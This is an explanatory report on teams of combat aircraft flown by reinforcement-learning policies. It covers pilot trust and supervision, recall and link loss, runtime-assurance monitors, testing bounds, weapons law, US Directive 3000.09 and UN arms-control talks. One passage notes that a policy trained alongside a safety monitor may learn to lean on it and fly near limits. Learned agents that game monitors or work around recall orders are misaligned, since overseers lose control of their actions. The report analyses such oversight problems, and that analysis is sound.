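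In *Explaining Strategic Decisions in Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Aerial Combat Tactics*, Selmonaj, Antonucci and colleagues (2025) reviewed existing explanation methods and adapted several to different simulated air combat scenarios. They aimed to connect the agents' tactics with reasoning that people can follow, and they name the lack of explanations as an obstacle to military use. Their summary reports insights into the models' behaviour, but no test with pilots. An explanation can seem sensible and still be wrong about why the policy acted. A useful test would be to show pilots an explanation and ask them to predict the team's next decision, including when the team is about to make a mistake.

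### Intervening in time

Two aircraft flying towards each other, each at 250 metres per second, close a kilometre in two seconds. If a person supervises four aircraft at that speed and looks at each for five seconds in turn, each one flies 3.75 km between looks. A switch that stops the policy is therefore useful only if the person is looking at the right aircraft and recognises the problem early enough.

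Pilots also have to divide their attention between supervision and other work. In a simulator study described in PsyPost's *Study on fighter pilots and drone swarms sheds light on the dynamics*, fighter pilots had to watch four uncrewed aircraft for errors, report unusual behaviour and choose one of the four for a strike on a ground target. One aircraft was unreliable in four of the six scenarios.

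How closely a pilot watches an agent depends partly on trust. A pilot may miss the agent's errors by trusting it too much, or take over unnecessarily by trusting it too little. The Air Combat Evolution programme aimed to measure, calibrate, increase and predict trust in combat autonomy, according to DARPA's *ACE*. Air Force test pilots flew in L-29 jet trainers at the University of Iowa so that researchers could measure how much the pilots trusted an agent to handle a dogfight while they managed the wider battle (DARPA, 2023).

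Highland, Schnell and colleagues (2022), in *Towards Human Objective Real-Time Trust of Autonomy Measures for Combat Aviation*, report an experiment with nine pilots in nine live-flight scenarios. Each pilot did a mission management task while monitoring an agent that controlled the aircraft in a dogfight. The researchers used eye tracking to measure how often pilots checked on the agent, and they recorded the pilots' workload and when they disengaged the agent. They compared these measures with conventional trust ratings and found that the measures could indicate trust during flight.

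Researchers couldn't yet tell whether a pilot's trust in the agent was appropriate. A pilot who never disengages the agent may have judged it correctly or may have stopped paying attention. To tell which, researchers would also need to know when the agent deserved trust.

Smith and Schnell (2026), in *Calibrating Pilot Awareness in Autonomous Combat Aircraft*, tested a system that helps pilots divide their attention. During live manoeuvres, pilots performed combat-related tasks better with the system than without it, reported more trust and had a lower workload. DARPA partly funded the work through Air Combat Evolution. The agents were only "simulated to be in control of the aircraft". More trust is an improvement only if the agent is reliable enough to justify it. Pilots' better performance on their other tasks is stronger evidence of a benefit, but it doesn't show that they would catch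 the agent's mistakes sooner.

A pilot's opinion of an agent may also depend on how difficult the opponent is. In *Measuring Perceived Agent Appropriateness in a Live-Flight Human-Autonomy Teaming Scenario* (2024), a human pilot followed an agent's directions in flights against opponents of low, medium and high difficulty. Six students from the Air Force Test Pilot School rated how appropriate the agent's behaviour was, and their ratings varied with difficulty. With only six participants, the evidence is weak, but it suggests that pilots who learn to trust an agent in easy practice fights may misjudge it in harder ones.

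One remedy is to show pilots how well the agent has done in similar situations. Slides from 2022 published by NDIA, a US defence industry association, describe a system that compares this record with signs of the pilot's current trust, such as heart rate and eye movements. Pilots who gave early feedback said an estimate of the chance of winning would have to be reliable to be useful. That reliability is hard to achieve because an unfamiliar opponent may create a situation with no similar cases on record.

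All these studies concern one agent in one aircraft. A person supervising a team also has to notice errors that arise only from how its members act together, such as two aircraft each leaving a task to the other.

### Recall, lost links and missing aircraft

Designers have to decide what an aircraft does when it loses contact with the person in charge. If it continues the mission, nobody can recall it, but if it returns to base, an opponent can defeat the mission by jamming the link.

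A compromise is to give the aircraft permission that expires unless someone renews it. If permission lasts 60 seconds after the last renewal, an aircraft that loses contact will begin to withdraw within a minute. A shorter period makes recall more dependable, but brief interruptions will end more missions. The choice depends on what the aircraft is allowed to do without contact. A long period may be acceptable for watching an area but not for using weapons.

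Links between teammates matter too. In Liu and colleagues' equations, each policy receives an average of summaries from all the aircraft:

g = (g₁ + g₂ + … + g_N) / N

Suppose each summary is a single number, and two aircraft have summaries of 6 and 2, so the average is 4. If the link fails, the first aircraft's software could replace the missing number with zero, which makes the average 3. It could keep the last value it received, which leaves the average at 4 but becomes less accurate over time. Or it could average only the summaries it still has, which gives 6. The policy could respond differently to each average, and unless training included lost links, it has had no chance to learn what they mean.

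Li and colleagues' policies don't have this problem, because each aircraft observes nothing about its teammate. For the same reason, if one aircraft withdraws, the other won't change its behavior, even if it is now alone against two opponents.

Selmonaj and colleagues' commander considers only the nearest teammate, so it can keep working when one of several aircraft withdraws. But in all three simulations, aircraft leave a team only by being destroyed or crossing the boundary. Destruction gives the survivors some practice with a smaller team, but not with an orderly withdrawal, in which the departing aircraft may need protection and the others may have to take over its task.

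None of the three studies reports testing how a team responds when an aircraft is recalled or a link fails. Developers could train for both by cutting links at random and ordering individual aircraft home at different points in a fight. They would also have to reward the team for the withdrawal, or it would learn to treat the order as a disadvantage to work around. Even a well-trained team would perform somewhat worse without a link, as the two aircraft with imperfect sensors did.

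### Runtime assurance

An automatic monitor may be able to react when no person can do so in time. *Runtime assurance* places such a monitor between the learned controller and the aircraft. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (2021) explains that developers design the monitor separately from the controller, so it can protect the aircraft without anyone having to understand the neural network.

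That paper's main example is the Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System (Auto GCAS), which stops fighters from flying into the ground. It works in a repeating cycle:

1. The system reads the aircraft's position, speed and orientation.
2. It predicts the path the aircraft would follow if an escape manoeuvre began now.
3. It compares that path with a stored map of the terrain.
4. If the path stays clear of the ground by a set margin, the system does nothing.
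5. If waiting any longer would make the path too low, it takes control, rolls the wings level and pulls up.
6. Once the aircraft is safe, it returns control.

If an aircraft is descending at 150 metres per second and takes one second to roll level, it loses 150 metres during the roll. If the pull-up then slows the descent by 40 metres per second every second, the aircraft loses another 150²/(2 × 40), or about 281 metres, before it stops descending. The escape uses about 431 metres in total, so to keep a 50-metre margin, the system has to act by the time the aircraft is about 481 metres above flat ground. At 600 metres the system can still wait, but one second later the aircraft would be at 450 metres, too low to keep the full margin.

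The calculation depends on an accurate prediction of the escape manoeuvre. According to the FAA VAIL project's *gcas details*, developers build this prediction from simulated or real flights of the manoeuvre in different conditions. Lockheed Martin's *Auto GCAS* describes the manoeuvre as a pull of five times the force of gravity, commanded at the last instant.

Switching to a backup like this is called a *Simplex* design. Another type of monitor makes the smallest change that keeps the aircraft safe. If u_L is the descent rate that the learned controller requests, h is the height above a minimum altitude, and κ (kappa) is a positive constant, the monitor could choose the descent rate u that solves

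minimise (u − u_L)² subject to u ≤ κh

With κ = 0.1 per second, an aircraft 100 metres above the minimum may descend at up to 10 metres per second, and one 20 metres above it may descend at up to 2. If the controller commands a descent of 15 metres per second at 100 metres above the minimum, the monitor reduces it to 10. The monitor leaves commands within the limit unchanged.

Auto GCAS has a good record with human pilots. The Aviationist's *Watch an F-16's Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance System save an unconscious pilot* (2016) describes how it recovered an F-16 after a student pilot lost consciousness in a turn that reached 8.4 g. The US Air Force Research Laboratory's undated *Automatic Ground Collision Avoidance* credits it with saving 12 pilots and 11 aircraft since September 2014.

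A learned policy would place different demands on a ground collision avoidance system (GCAS). The FAA VAIL project's *gcas introduction* says the most important requirement is to do no harm, so the system turns itself off if it can't verify the data from its orientation sensors. A pilot can then still look outside and fly. In an uncrewed aircraft, the learned policy may depend on the same faulty sensors, so the protection could disappear when it is most needed.

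A policy may also learn to rely on the monitor. If training includes the monitor and triggering it carries no penalty, training does not discourage the policy from approaching the limit. The aircraft may still be safe, but a system meant for emergencies becomes part of normal flying, so its rare failures matter more.

A manoeuvre that saves one aircraft can endanger a teammate. For example, an aircraft that pulls up to avoid the ground may fly into the path of a teammate above. Escape manoeuvres therefore have to be compatible with one another as well as individually safe. This gets harder as the team grows, because four aircraft form 6 pairs that have to stay apart, and ten form 45.

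### Flight limits and judgements about targets

Ground avoidance suits runtime assurance because altitude is measurable, the aircraft's motion is predictable, and everyone agrees that hitting the ground is a failure. But no sensor directly measures whether an aircraft is a legitimate target. A monitor checking this would need an identification system, and that system's mistakes would lead to mistakes by the monitor.

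Suppose 20 of 1,000 detected aircraft are hostile, and an identification system classifies both hostile and neutral aircraft correctly 99% of the time. It will label about 20 hostile aircraft correctly, but also about 10 of the 980 neutral ones as hostile. About a third of the aircraft it labels hostile are therefore neutral. Accuracy may be lower than 99% in a real fight, where an opponent might imitate neutral traffic.

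The monitor has a simple backup, which is to hold fire. This prevents a wrongful attack but, unlike a pull-up, may endanger others by leaving a teammate or people on the ground undefended. Choosing between those risks requires judging the situation, and the legal duties that apply to an attack also depend on such judgements.

Monitors can still enforce rules that software can check. *Mission-Level Runtime Assurance Framework for Autonomous Driving* (2026) notes that most runtime filters protect the vehicle itself, for example by avoiding collisions. It proposes also checking whether a command would make the rest of the mission impossible, for example by entering a restricted region or using up the remaining budget. A similar monitor for an aircraft could reject any order that would leave too little fuel to return to base, or block weapons use outside an approved area. This would make recall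 more dependable, but it wouldn't show that an attack inside the approved area was right.

### What trials without a failure can show

Developers also need evidence of how often the whole system fails. Suppose it completes n independent trials without a failure. If its true failure rate is p, the chance of this happening is (1 − p)ⁿ. The highest failure rate that remains plausible at 95% confidence is the one for which this chance is 5%:

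(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For 300 trials, p is about 1%. The bound shrinks roughly in proportion to the number of trials:

| Trials without a failure | 30 | 300 | 3,000 | 30,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest plausible failure rate | 9.5% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.01% |

A failure rate of 1% per flight is high for an aircraft, because it gives a 63% chance of at least one failure over 100 flights. A single failure in the 300 trials would raise the upper bound on the failure rate from 1% to about 1.6%.

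AFRL's *USAF Test Pilot School and DARPA announce breakthrough in aerospace machine learning* reports that the X-62A's safety pilots never had to use their safety switch during the dogfights. If there had been 30 independent dogfights, the true intervention rate could still have been as high as 9.5% per dogfight (the 95% upper confidence bound).

Developers of self-driving cars use a similar measure, the distance driven per disengagement. A briefing on trust from the FAA (2022), the US aviation regulator, cites a warning that miles alone are not enough. The measure also depends on the supervisor, since it improves if a driver or pilot stops noticing errors.

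Developers can run many trials in simulation, but the resulting bound on the failure rate applies only to the simulator. The X-62A flights showed some differences from simulated results, as DARPA expected. The bound also applies only to the version tested, so it doesn't directly limit the failure rate of a version updated overnight.

The trials also have to resemble the conditions of use. If a policy fails only in a situation that occurs once in 1,000 trials, its average failure rate is below 1%. But an opponent that can create that situation at will can make the policy fail every time.

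## Law, military policy and international stability

When such a failure leads to an unlawful attack, people and states are responsible, because the law of armed conflict (also called international humanitarian law) places duties on them and not on software. A commander who sends out a learned team therefore needs a fair idea of what it will do.

No treaty deals specifically with autonomous weapons, but existing law applies to them, as Anews' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026) explains. That law's main rules for attacks require distinction, proportionality and precautions.

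### The rules for attacks

Distinction means directing attacks only at combatants and military objectives. An enemy fighter is clearly a military objective, so air combat is an easier case than fighting in a town. But an airliner is not a military objective, and the law also protects crew who parachute from an aircraft in distress. Policies trained in simulations with only two opposing teams, such as Li and colleagues', have not been trained to avoid attacking protected people or aircraft.

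Proportionality forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the concrete and direct military advantage. In air combat, falling wreckage or a missile that misses could harm civilians. A designer could subtract expected harm from the reward, but the military advantage of destroying an aircraft depends on the wider battle. Suppose destroying a certain aircraft is worth 10 if it is about to bomb a city and 1 if it is flying home, and the expected harm counts as 3. A policy that can't tell these cases apart and values both at their average of 5.5 will attack in both, while a commander who knows which case applies and uses the same numbers would attack only in the first. The law doesn't set these numbers, so someone would also have to justify the scale.

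Precautions include doing everything feasible to verify a target, and cancelling an attack if the target turns out to be protected. In a team, one aircraft may identify a target that another attacks. If teammates' reports were always correct in training, the attacker would not have been rewarded for checking them. A correction may also arrive too late to cancel the attack.

A commander can take some precautions before take-off by limiting where and for how long the team may attack. But choosing those limits requires predicting the team's behaviour, which depends partly on the opponent. According to Anews, the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) sees a problem for legal compliance because the effects of autonomous weapons are hard to foresee and contain.

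### Reviewing a weapon that changes

Article 36 of the 1977 Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions requires states to determine whether a new weapon would be unlawful in some or all circumstances. The United States never ratified the protocol but reviews weapons under its own rules. States carry out these reviews themselves, and few publish the results.

A learned policy might change overnight, as Shield AI hopes its software eventually will, while a missile design can stay much the same for years after its review. When a policy is retrained, reviewers have to decide whether it is still the weapon they approved.

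Counting the changed weights in the network doesn't help, because retraining can alter nearly all of them while hardly affecting behaviour. A better approach is to run both versions on the same recorded situations and measure how often they choose differently:

D = (number of situations with different actions) / (number of situations)

Suppose the two versions of the policy act differently in 100 of 100,000 situations, so D is 0.1%. If only 200 of the 100,000 situations involve a neutral aircraft, and all 100 differences are among them, the new version acts differently in half of the cases that matter most to a lawyer. Limiting how much each training update can change the policy isn't enough either, because the changes compound. If each update can multiply the probability of a rare action by 1.2, ten updates can raise it from 2% to about 12%.

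Reviewers also have to consider which aircraft will fly together. If four interchangeable aircraft can each carry one of two policy versions, there are five possible mixtures, and with three versions there are 15. In Geles and colleagues' work on racing drones, policies that avoided one another almost perfectly did much worse when each flew with copies of itself. An air force could update a whole team at once, but allies who train their policies separately would also need to test them together.

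*Defining Autonomy*, from the US think tank CSIS, calls for a wider definition that treats the whole "kill chain", from detecting a target to attacking it, as a weapon system. For a team of aircraft that divide those jobs among themselves, this seems more sensible than reviewing each aircraft alone.

### US Directive 3000.09

The main US policy on autonomous and semi-autonomous functions in weapons is *Department of Defense Directive 3000.09* (2023), which replaced a 2012 version. One of its aims is to reduce the probability and consequences of failures that could lead to "unintended engagements".

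Under the directive, a weapon is autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. If a team of aircraft flown by learned policies chose its own targets, it would be autonomous, even if a supervisor could override it. If a person chose the targets and the policies only worked out how to reach them, the team would be semi-autonomous. A hierarchical policy could therefore fall into either category, depending on whether a person or software makes the upper-level decisions.

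Weapons in both categories must let commanders and operators "exercise appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". A person doesn't have to approve every attack, and might instead exercise judgment by deciding when and where to activate the weapon. In NOTUS's *The U.S. Military’s AI Policy Is Up For Debate*, the Pentagon claims that under the directive a human operator "has always been in the loop". That claim goes further than the directive, which has an approval process for weapons that select and attack targets without further human input.

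The Department of Defense's *DoD Announces Update to DoD Directive 3000.09, 'Autonomy In Weapon Systems'* notes that the directive requires realistic trials. The weapon must work as expected against adaptive adversaries who use realistic countermeasures. Most published team experiments would fall short of this standard. But the directive sets no maximum failure rate and no minimum for how hard the adversary must try, so two programmes could both claim to meet it after very different tests.

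Autonomous weapons also need approval from senior officials before formal development and again before fielding. According to the text in the Emerging Technology Observatory's *DoDD 3000.09 ("Autonomy in weapon systems")*, an approved weapon needs a new review if its algorithms, missions, environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures "substantially differ" from those approved. Including countermeasures makes sense for a learned team, because a new opponent changes the task. It is hard to judge whether a difference is substantial, particularly for software that developers retrain often.

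Some weapons are exempt from senior review, including semi-autonomous weapons and systems that use non-lethal, non-kinetic force, such as jamming, against equipment. Supervised systems that target objects to defend bases or crewed vehicles from sudden or massed attacks are also exempt, and the 2023 version extended this exemption to the defense of uncrewed vehicles. A learned team protecting an uncrewed aircraft might therefore qualify, at least against missiles and other uncrewed aircraft. The deputy secretary of defense can also waive most of the senior review in cases of "urgent military need", as Breaking Defense points out, but not the legal review.

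Outsiders can't tell how well this process works. Human Rights Watch (2023) cites a 2019 US Congressional Research Service report that found no weapon known to have gone through senior review under the 2012 version of the directive. When campaigners asked again in January 2023, a Pentagon official declined to discuss individual systems. Scharre (2023), who led the drafting of the original directive, calls the 2023 version the first major policy update since 2012.

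### A revision due in September 2026

On 5 June 2026, President Trump signed the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), which ordered a revised directive within 90 days, by 3 September, and annual reviews after that. The memorandum is intended to speed up the adoption of AI while keeping systems reliable, robust and controllable. Its definition of robustness includes maintaining a level of performance outside a system's intended operating conditions, which for a learned team could include fights against opponents absent from training.

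No revised directive appears to have become public by early December. On 16 September, nearly two weeks after the deadline, Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026) still described the 2023 text as the policy in force.

Tan (2026), in *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, favours updating the existing definitions because people disagree about what an autonomous weapon is. The Office of Senator Ruben Gallego published a letter warning against any revision of the Pentagon's directive that shortens testing or reduces the room for human judgment. In June, a Senate committee approved a draft defence bill that would write "appropriate levels of human judgment" into law, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules*. If the bill passed, the Pentagon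 would need Congress to change that requirement, whereas it can revise its directive itself.

US targeting doctrine is moving towards more autonomy. A version approved in April 2026 says that the speed of future war "may require the joint force to adopt completely autonomous systems", according to NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*. The doctrine also acknowledges "serious moral and legal dilemmas". The Pentagon responded that its AI doesn't select or strike targets autonomously. That response concerns current practice, so it doesn't contradict the doctrine's statement about future war.

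Faster adoption will put pressure on reviewers. *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command* (Vincent, 2026) reports that the Pentagon wants the new command to begin operating by October 2027. A September memo that covers counter-drone weapons, but not air combat teams, calls for legal reviews within ten days of receiving the necessary information. ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* adds that the armed services may not repeat a safety review for the same use unless a material change creates new risk. If a similar rule applied to air combat teams trained by reinforcement learning, someone would have to decide whether each round of retraining was such a change.

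The Pentagon may not have enough staff to follow its guidelines for responsible AI well. The Government Accountability Office, which audits the government for Congress, surveyed officials from ten of the Pentagon's more than 300 AI projects. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) reports that officials from three of the ten didn't know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system after deployment. The sample was small, and some of the projects were at an early stage. The division that helps staff follow the guidelines had filled only three of its ten authorised posts by February.

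### Chinese and British policy

China set out its main public position in a 2022 working paper for an international expert group. The paper proposes banning "unacceptable" autonomous weapons and regulating the rest. An unacceptable weapon is lethal, operates entirely without human control, can't be stopped once started, kills indiscriminately, and learns in ways that exceed human expectations.

If a weapon needs all five features to count as unacceptable, the ban would be very narrow. It wouldn't cover a team that a person could recall, or a policy that stopped learning before it entered service, even if nobody could predict how that policy would respond to a new opponent. A published position also doesn't establish what China's armed forces would approve in practice.

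The United Kingdom's 2022 policy requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. That could mean real-time supervision or limits that people set beforehand. Like the US directive, the policy would allow a team of trained agents to attack without a person approving each attack, provided that someone had judged the arrangement suitable. British and US officials could use similar words and still disagree about whether the same aircraft was acceptable.

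### The international talks

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than a decade under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose protocols cover weapons such as mines and blinding lasers. The treaty has 128 parties, any of which can block a decision.

The treaty's group of governmental experts had agreed on elements of a possible set of rules before the Seventh Review Conference in November 2026, but not on whether the rules should be binding. Brazil, Austria, Belgium, Ireland, Mexico, New Zealand and Panama proposed negotiating a binding agreement, but the proposal failed, as Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement* reports.

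The conference ended early on 21 November with a compromise. The experts will spend two years developing an instrument and recommend whether it should be binding, according to Anews' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026). The UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, called this a "significant achievement". Beatrice Fihn, founder of the advocacy group Lex International, told reporters it was "pushing the can down the road", according to CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks*. The mandate is formal progress, but decisions still require consensus, so one state could block a treaty in 2028.

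The General Assembly doesn't have this rule. In October, its First Committee, which handles disarmament, voted 163 to 5 for a resolution calling for negotiations. The United States, Russia, Belarus, Israel and North Korea voted against it, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *UN chief urges ‘action’ to rein in ‘merciless’ autonomous weapons* (2026). Committee resolutions normally go to the full Assembly in December. In December 2025, the Assembly had approved a broader resolution on military AI by 167 votes to 5, with 5 abstentions. That resolution led only to informal exchanges in Geneva, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*.

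Treaty supporters could use the UN General Assembly to start negotiations outside the CCW, as states did for the 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons. No single state could then block the talks, but opponents could refuse to join the treaty. A treaty without the main builders of uncrewed fighters would have little direct effect on air combat.

About 100 states wanted binding rules on autonomous weapons soon. Their main reasons were that machines shouldn't make decisions about using force without human control, that responsibility for civilian deaths could become unclear, and that the technology was spreading faster than the talks were moving. Ukraine, which depends heavily on drones in its war with Russia, supported a protocol or was open to one, according to LB.ua's *Росія заблокувала домовленість про обмеження автономної зброї під час переговорів в ООН* (2026).

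The United States, Russia and Israel opposed binding commitments. The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) reports that Russia's procedural objections also forced the cancellation of several formal meetings. Washington and Moscow have long argued that existing law is sufficient. The US memorandum from June adds that AI can make operations more precise and reduce harm to civilians, and that rivals are developing it with little regard for human oversight. Greater precision could protect civilians, but not those aboard an airliner that the system has misidentified.

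The ICRC wants a binding ban on unpredictable autonomous weapons and on those that directly target people, with restrictions on others. A team that attacked only military aircraft might avoid the ban on targeting people, even though crewed aircraft have people inside. The ban on unpredictable weapons would be harder to avoid, because developers may be unable to predict what an opponent can make a policy do, even if the policy always gives the same output for the same input. A treaty would need to specify how much testing, and against which opponents, is enough to show that a weapon is predictable.

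### How learned teams could affect a crisis

Two patrols that meet near a disputed border may both want to avoid a fight. Training usually treats the encounter as a contest with a winner and a loser, and starts each episode with the fight already under way. This gives the policy no incentive to learn how to end an encounter that neither government wants.

Opposing policies can also interact in ways that neither side has tested. Suppose each side's flying has a threat level. The first side responds at *a* times the other's level, and the second responds at *b* times the first's new level. Each full exchange then multiplies the threat by

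a × b

If two policies respond at *a* and *b* times the threat level they meet, the threat fades when the product of *a* and *b* is below 1 and keeps rising when it is above 1. Suppose *a* is 0.8 and *b* is 1.5, and each developer tests only against a cautious script that responds at 0.5 times the level it meets. The products are 0.4 and 0.75, so both policies seem safe. When they meet each other, the product is 1.2, and the threat grows more than tenfold in 13 exchanges. Someone may have time to make a phone call if each exchange takes a minute, but not if it takes a second.

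Real policies won't follow such a simple rule, and developers might find the problem by testing against more aggressive opponents. But they wouldn't have the other side's actual policy to test against, and might not know when it had changed.

Speed creates a second danger. If one side waits for human approval and the other doesn't, the side that waits may lose aircraft. Both then have a reason to remove the delay, even if both would be safer with it. A slower encounter gives officials time to decide that an attack was an accident. At a US congressional hearing in September, Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, questioned whether a person supervising several AI systems could recognise a mistake and intervene in time, according to Military Times.

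Losing an uncrewed aircraft may create less pressure to retaliate than losing a pilot. After Iran shot down a US surveillance drone in June 2019, President Trump called off a retaliatory strike, saying that the expected death toll was out of proportion to the loss of an unmanned aircraft. This is only one case, however, and having no crew at risk could also make governments more willing to send aircraft into dangerous places.

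Software may also fly more consistently than people. In April 2001, a Chinese fighter collided with a US surveillance aircraft near Hainan. The Chinese pilot died, and China held the 24 Americans for 11 days. Each government blamed the other's flying. A controller that strictly enforced a minimum distance might have prevented the collision, and developers could test such a controller in millions of simulated encounters. This is a good argument for limits on separation, which sensors can measure, but a weaker one for letting a learned policy decide whether the other aircraft is about to attack, because the tests may not include the opponent the policy meets.

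The danger depends a lot on how armed forces use these systems. Uncrewed patrols that keep their distance and can't attack without permission could make a crisis safer, but teams that compete to react first could make it worse. There is too little experience with teams trained by reinforcement learning to say which use will be more common.

### What inspectors could check

States could agree to keep a person in charge of attacks, but an aircraft that needs a person's approval to attack may look the same from outside as one that doesn't. Even after an attack, public information doesn't always show how much a person was involved.

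Inspectors could check an aircraft's software by comparing its cryptographic hash, a short fingerprint calculated from the file, with the hash of the version both sides had registered. A match would show that the aircraft carried that version, but not how the learned policy behaves. The owner could also load another version after the inspectors left.

Inspectors would need to run the policy in many simulated fights to examine its behaviour. Researchers used this kind of access to train adversaries that beat the Go program KataGo. An inspection could therefore give a rival the means to find the team's weaknesses, and few air forces would accept that. A third party could run the tests and report only the results, but both sides would have to trust it with the simulator and some of their most sensitive software.

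Controlling the research would be difficult. Published work on learned air combat comes from China, Switzerland, Sweden and the United States, among other countries, and some of the code is open. The hardware can also be modest. Sun and Tan ran their simulator on a desktop processor, and Selmonaj and colleagues trained teams on a 32-core machine. Inspectors can't find training like this by looking for unusually large data centres. Civilian researchers use many of the same methods, including for drone racing, so banning them would affect far more than weapons.

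A country with a trained policy still needs combat aircraft, good sensors and accurate data on missiles, which are much harder to obtain than simulation code. Other states can at least estimate how many aircraft it has, so agreements may work better if they limit things that the other side can observe. In 2014, the United States and China agreed on non-binding rules of behaviour for military encounters, and they added rules for aircraft in 2015. Similar rules for uncrewed teams could set minimum distances, which each side could check with its own radar. However, neither side could learn from these rules whether the other would have a person choose targets if fighting began.
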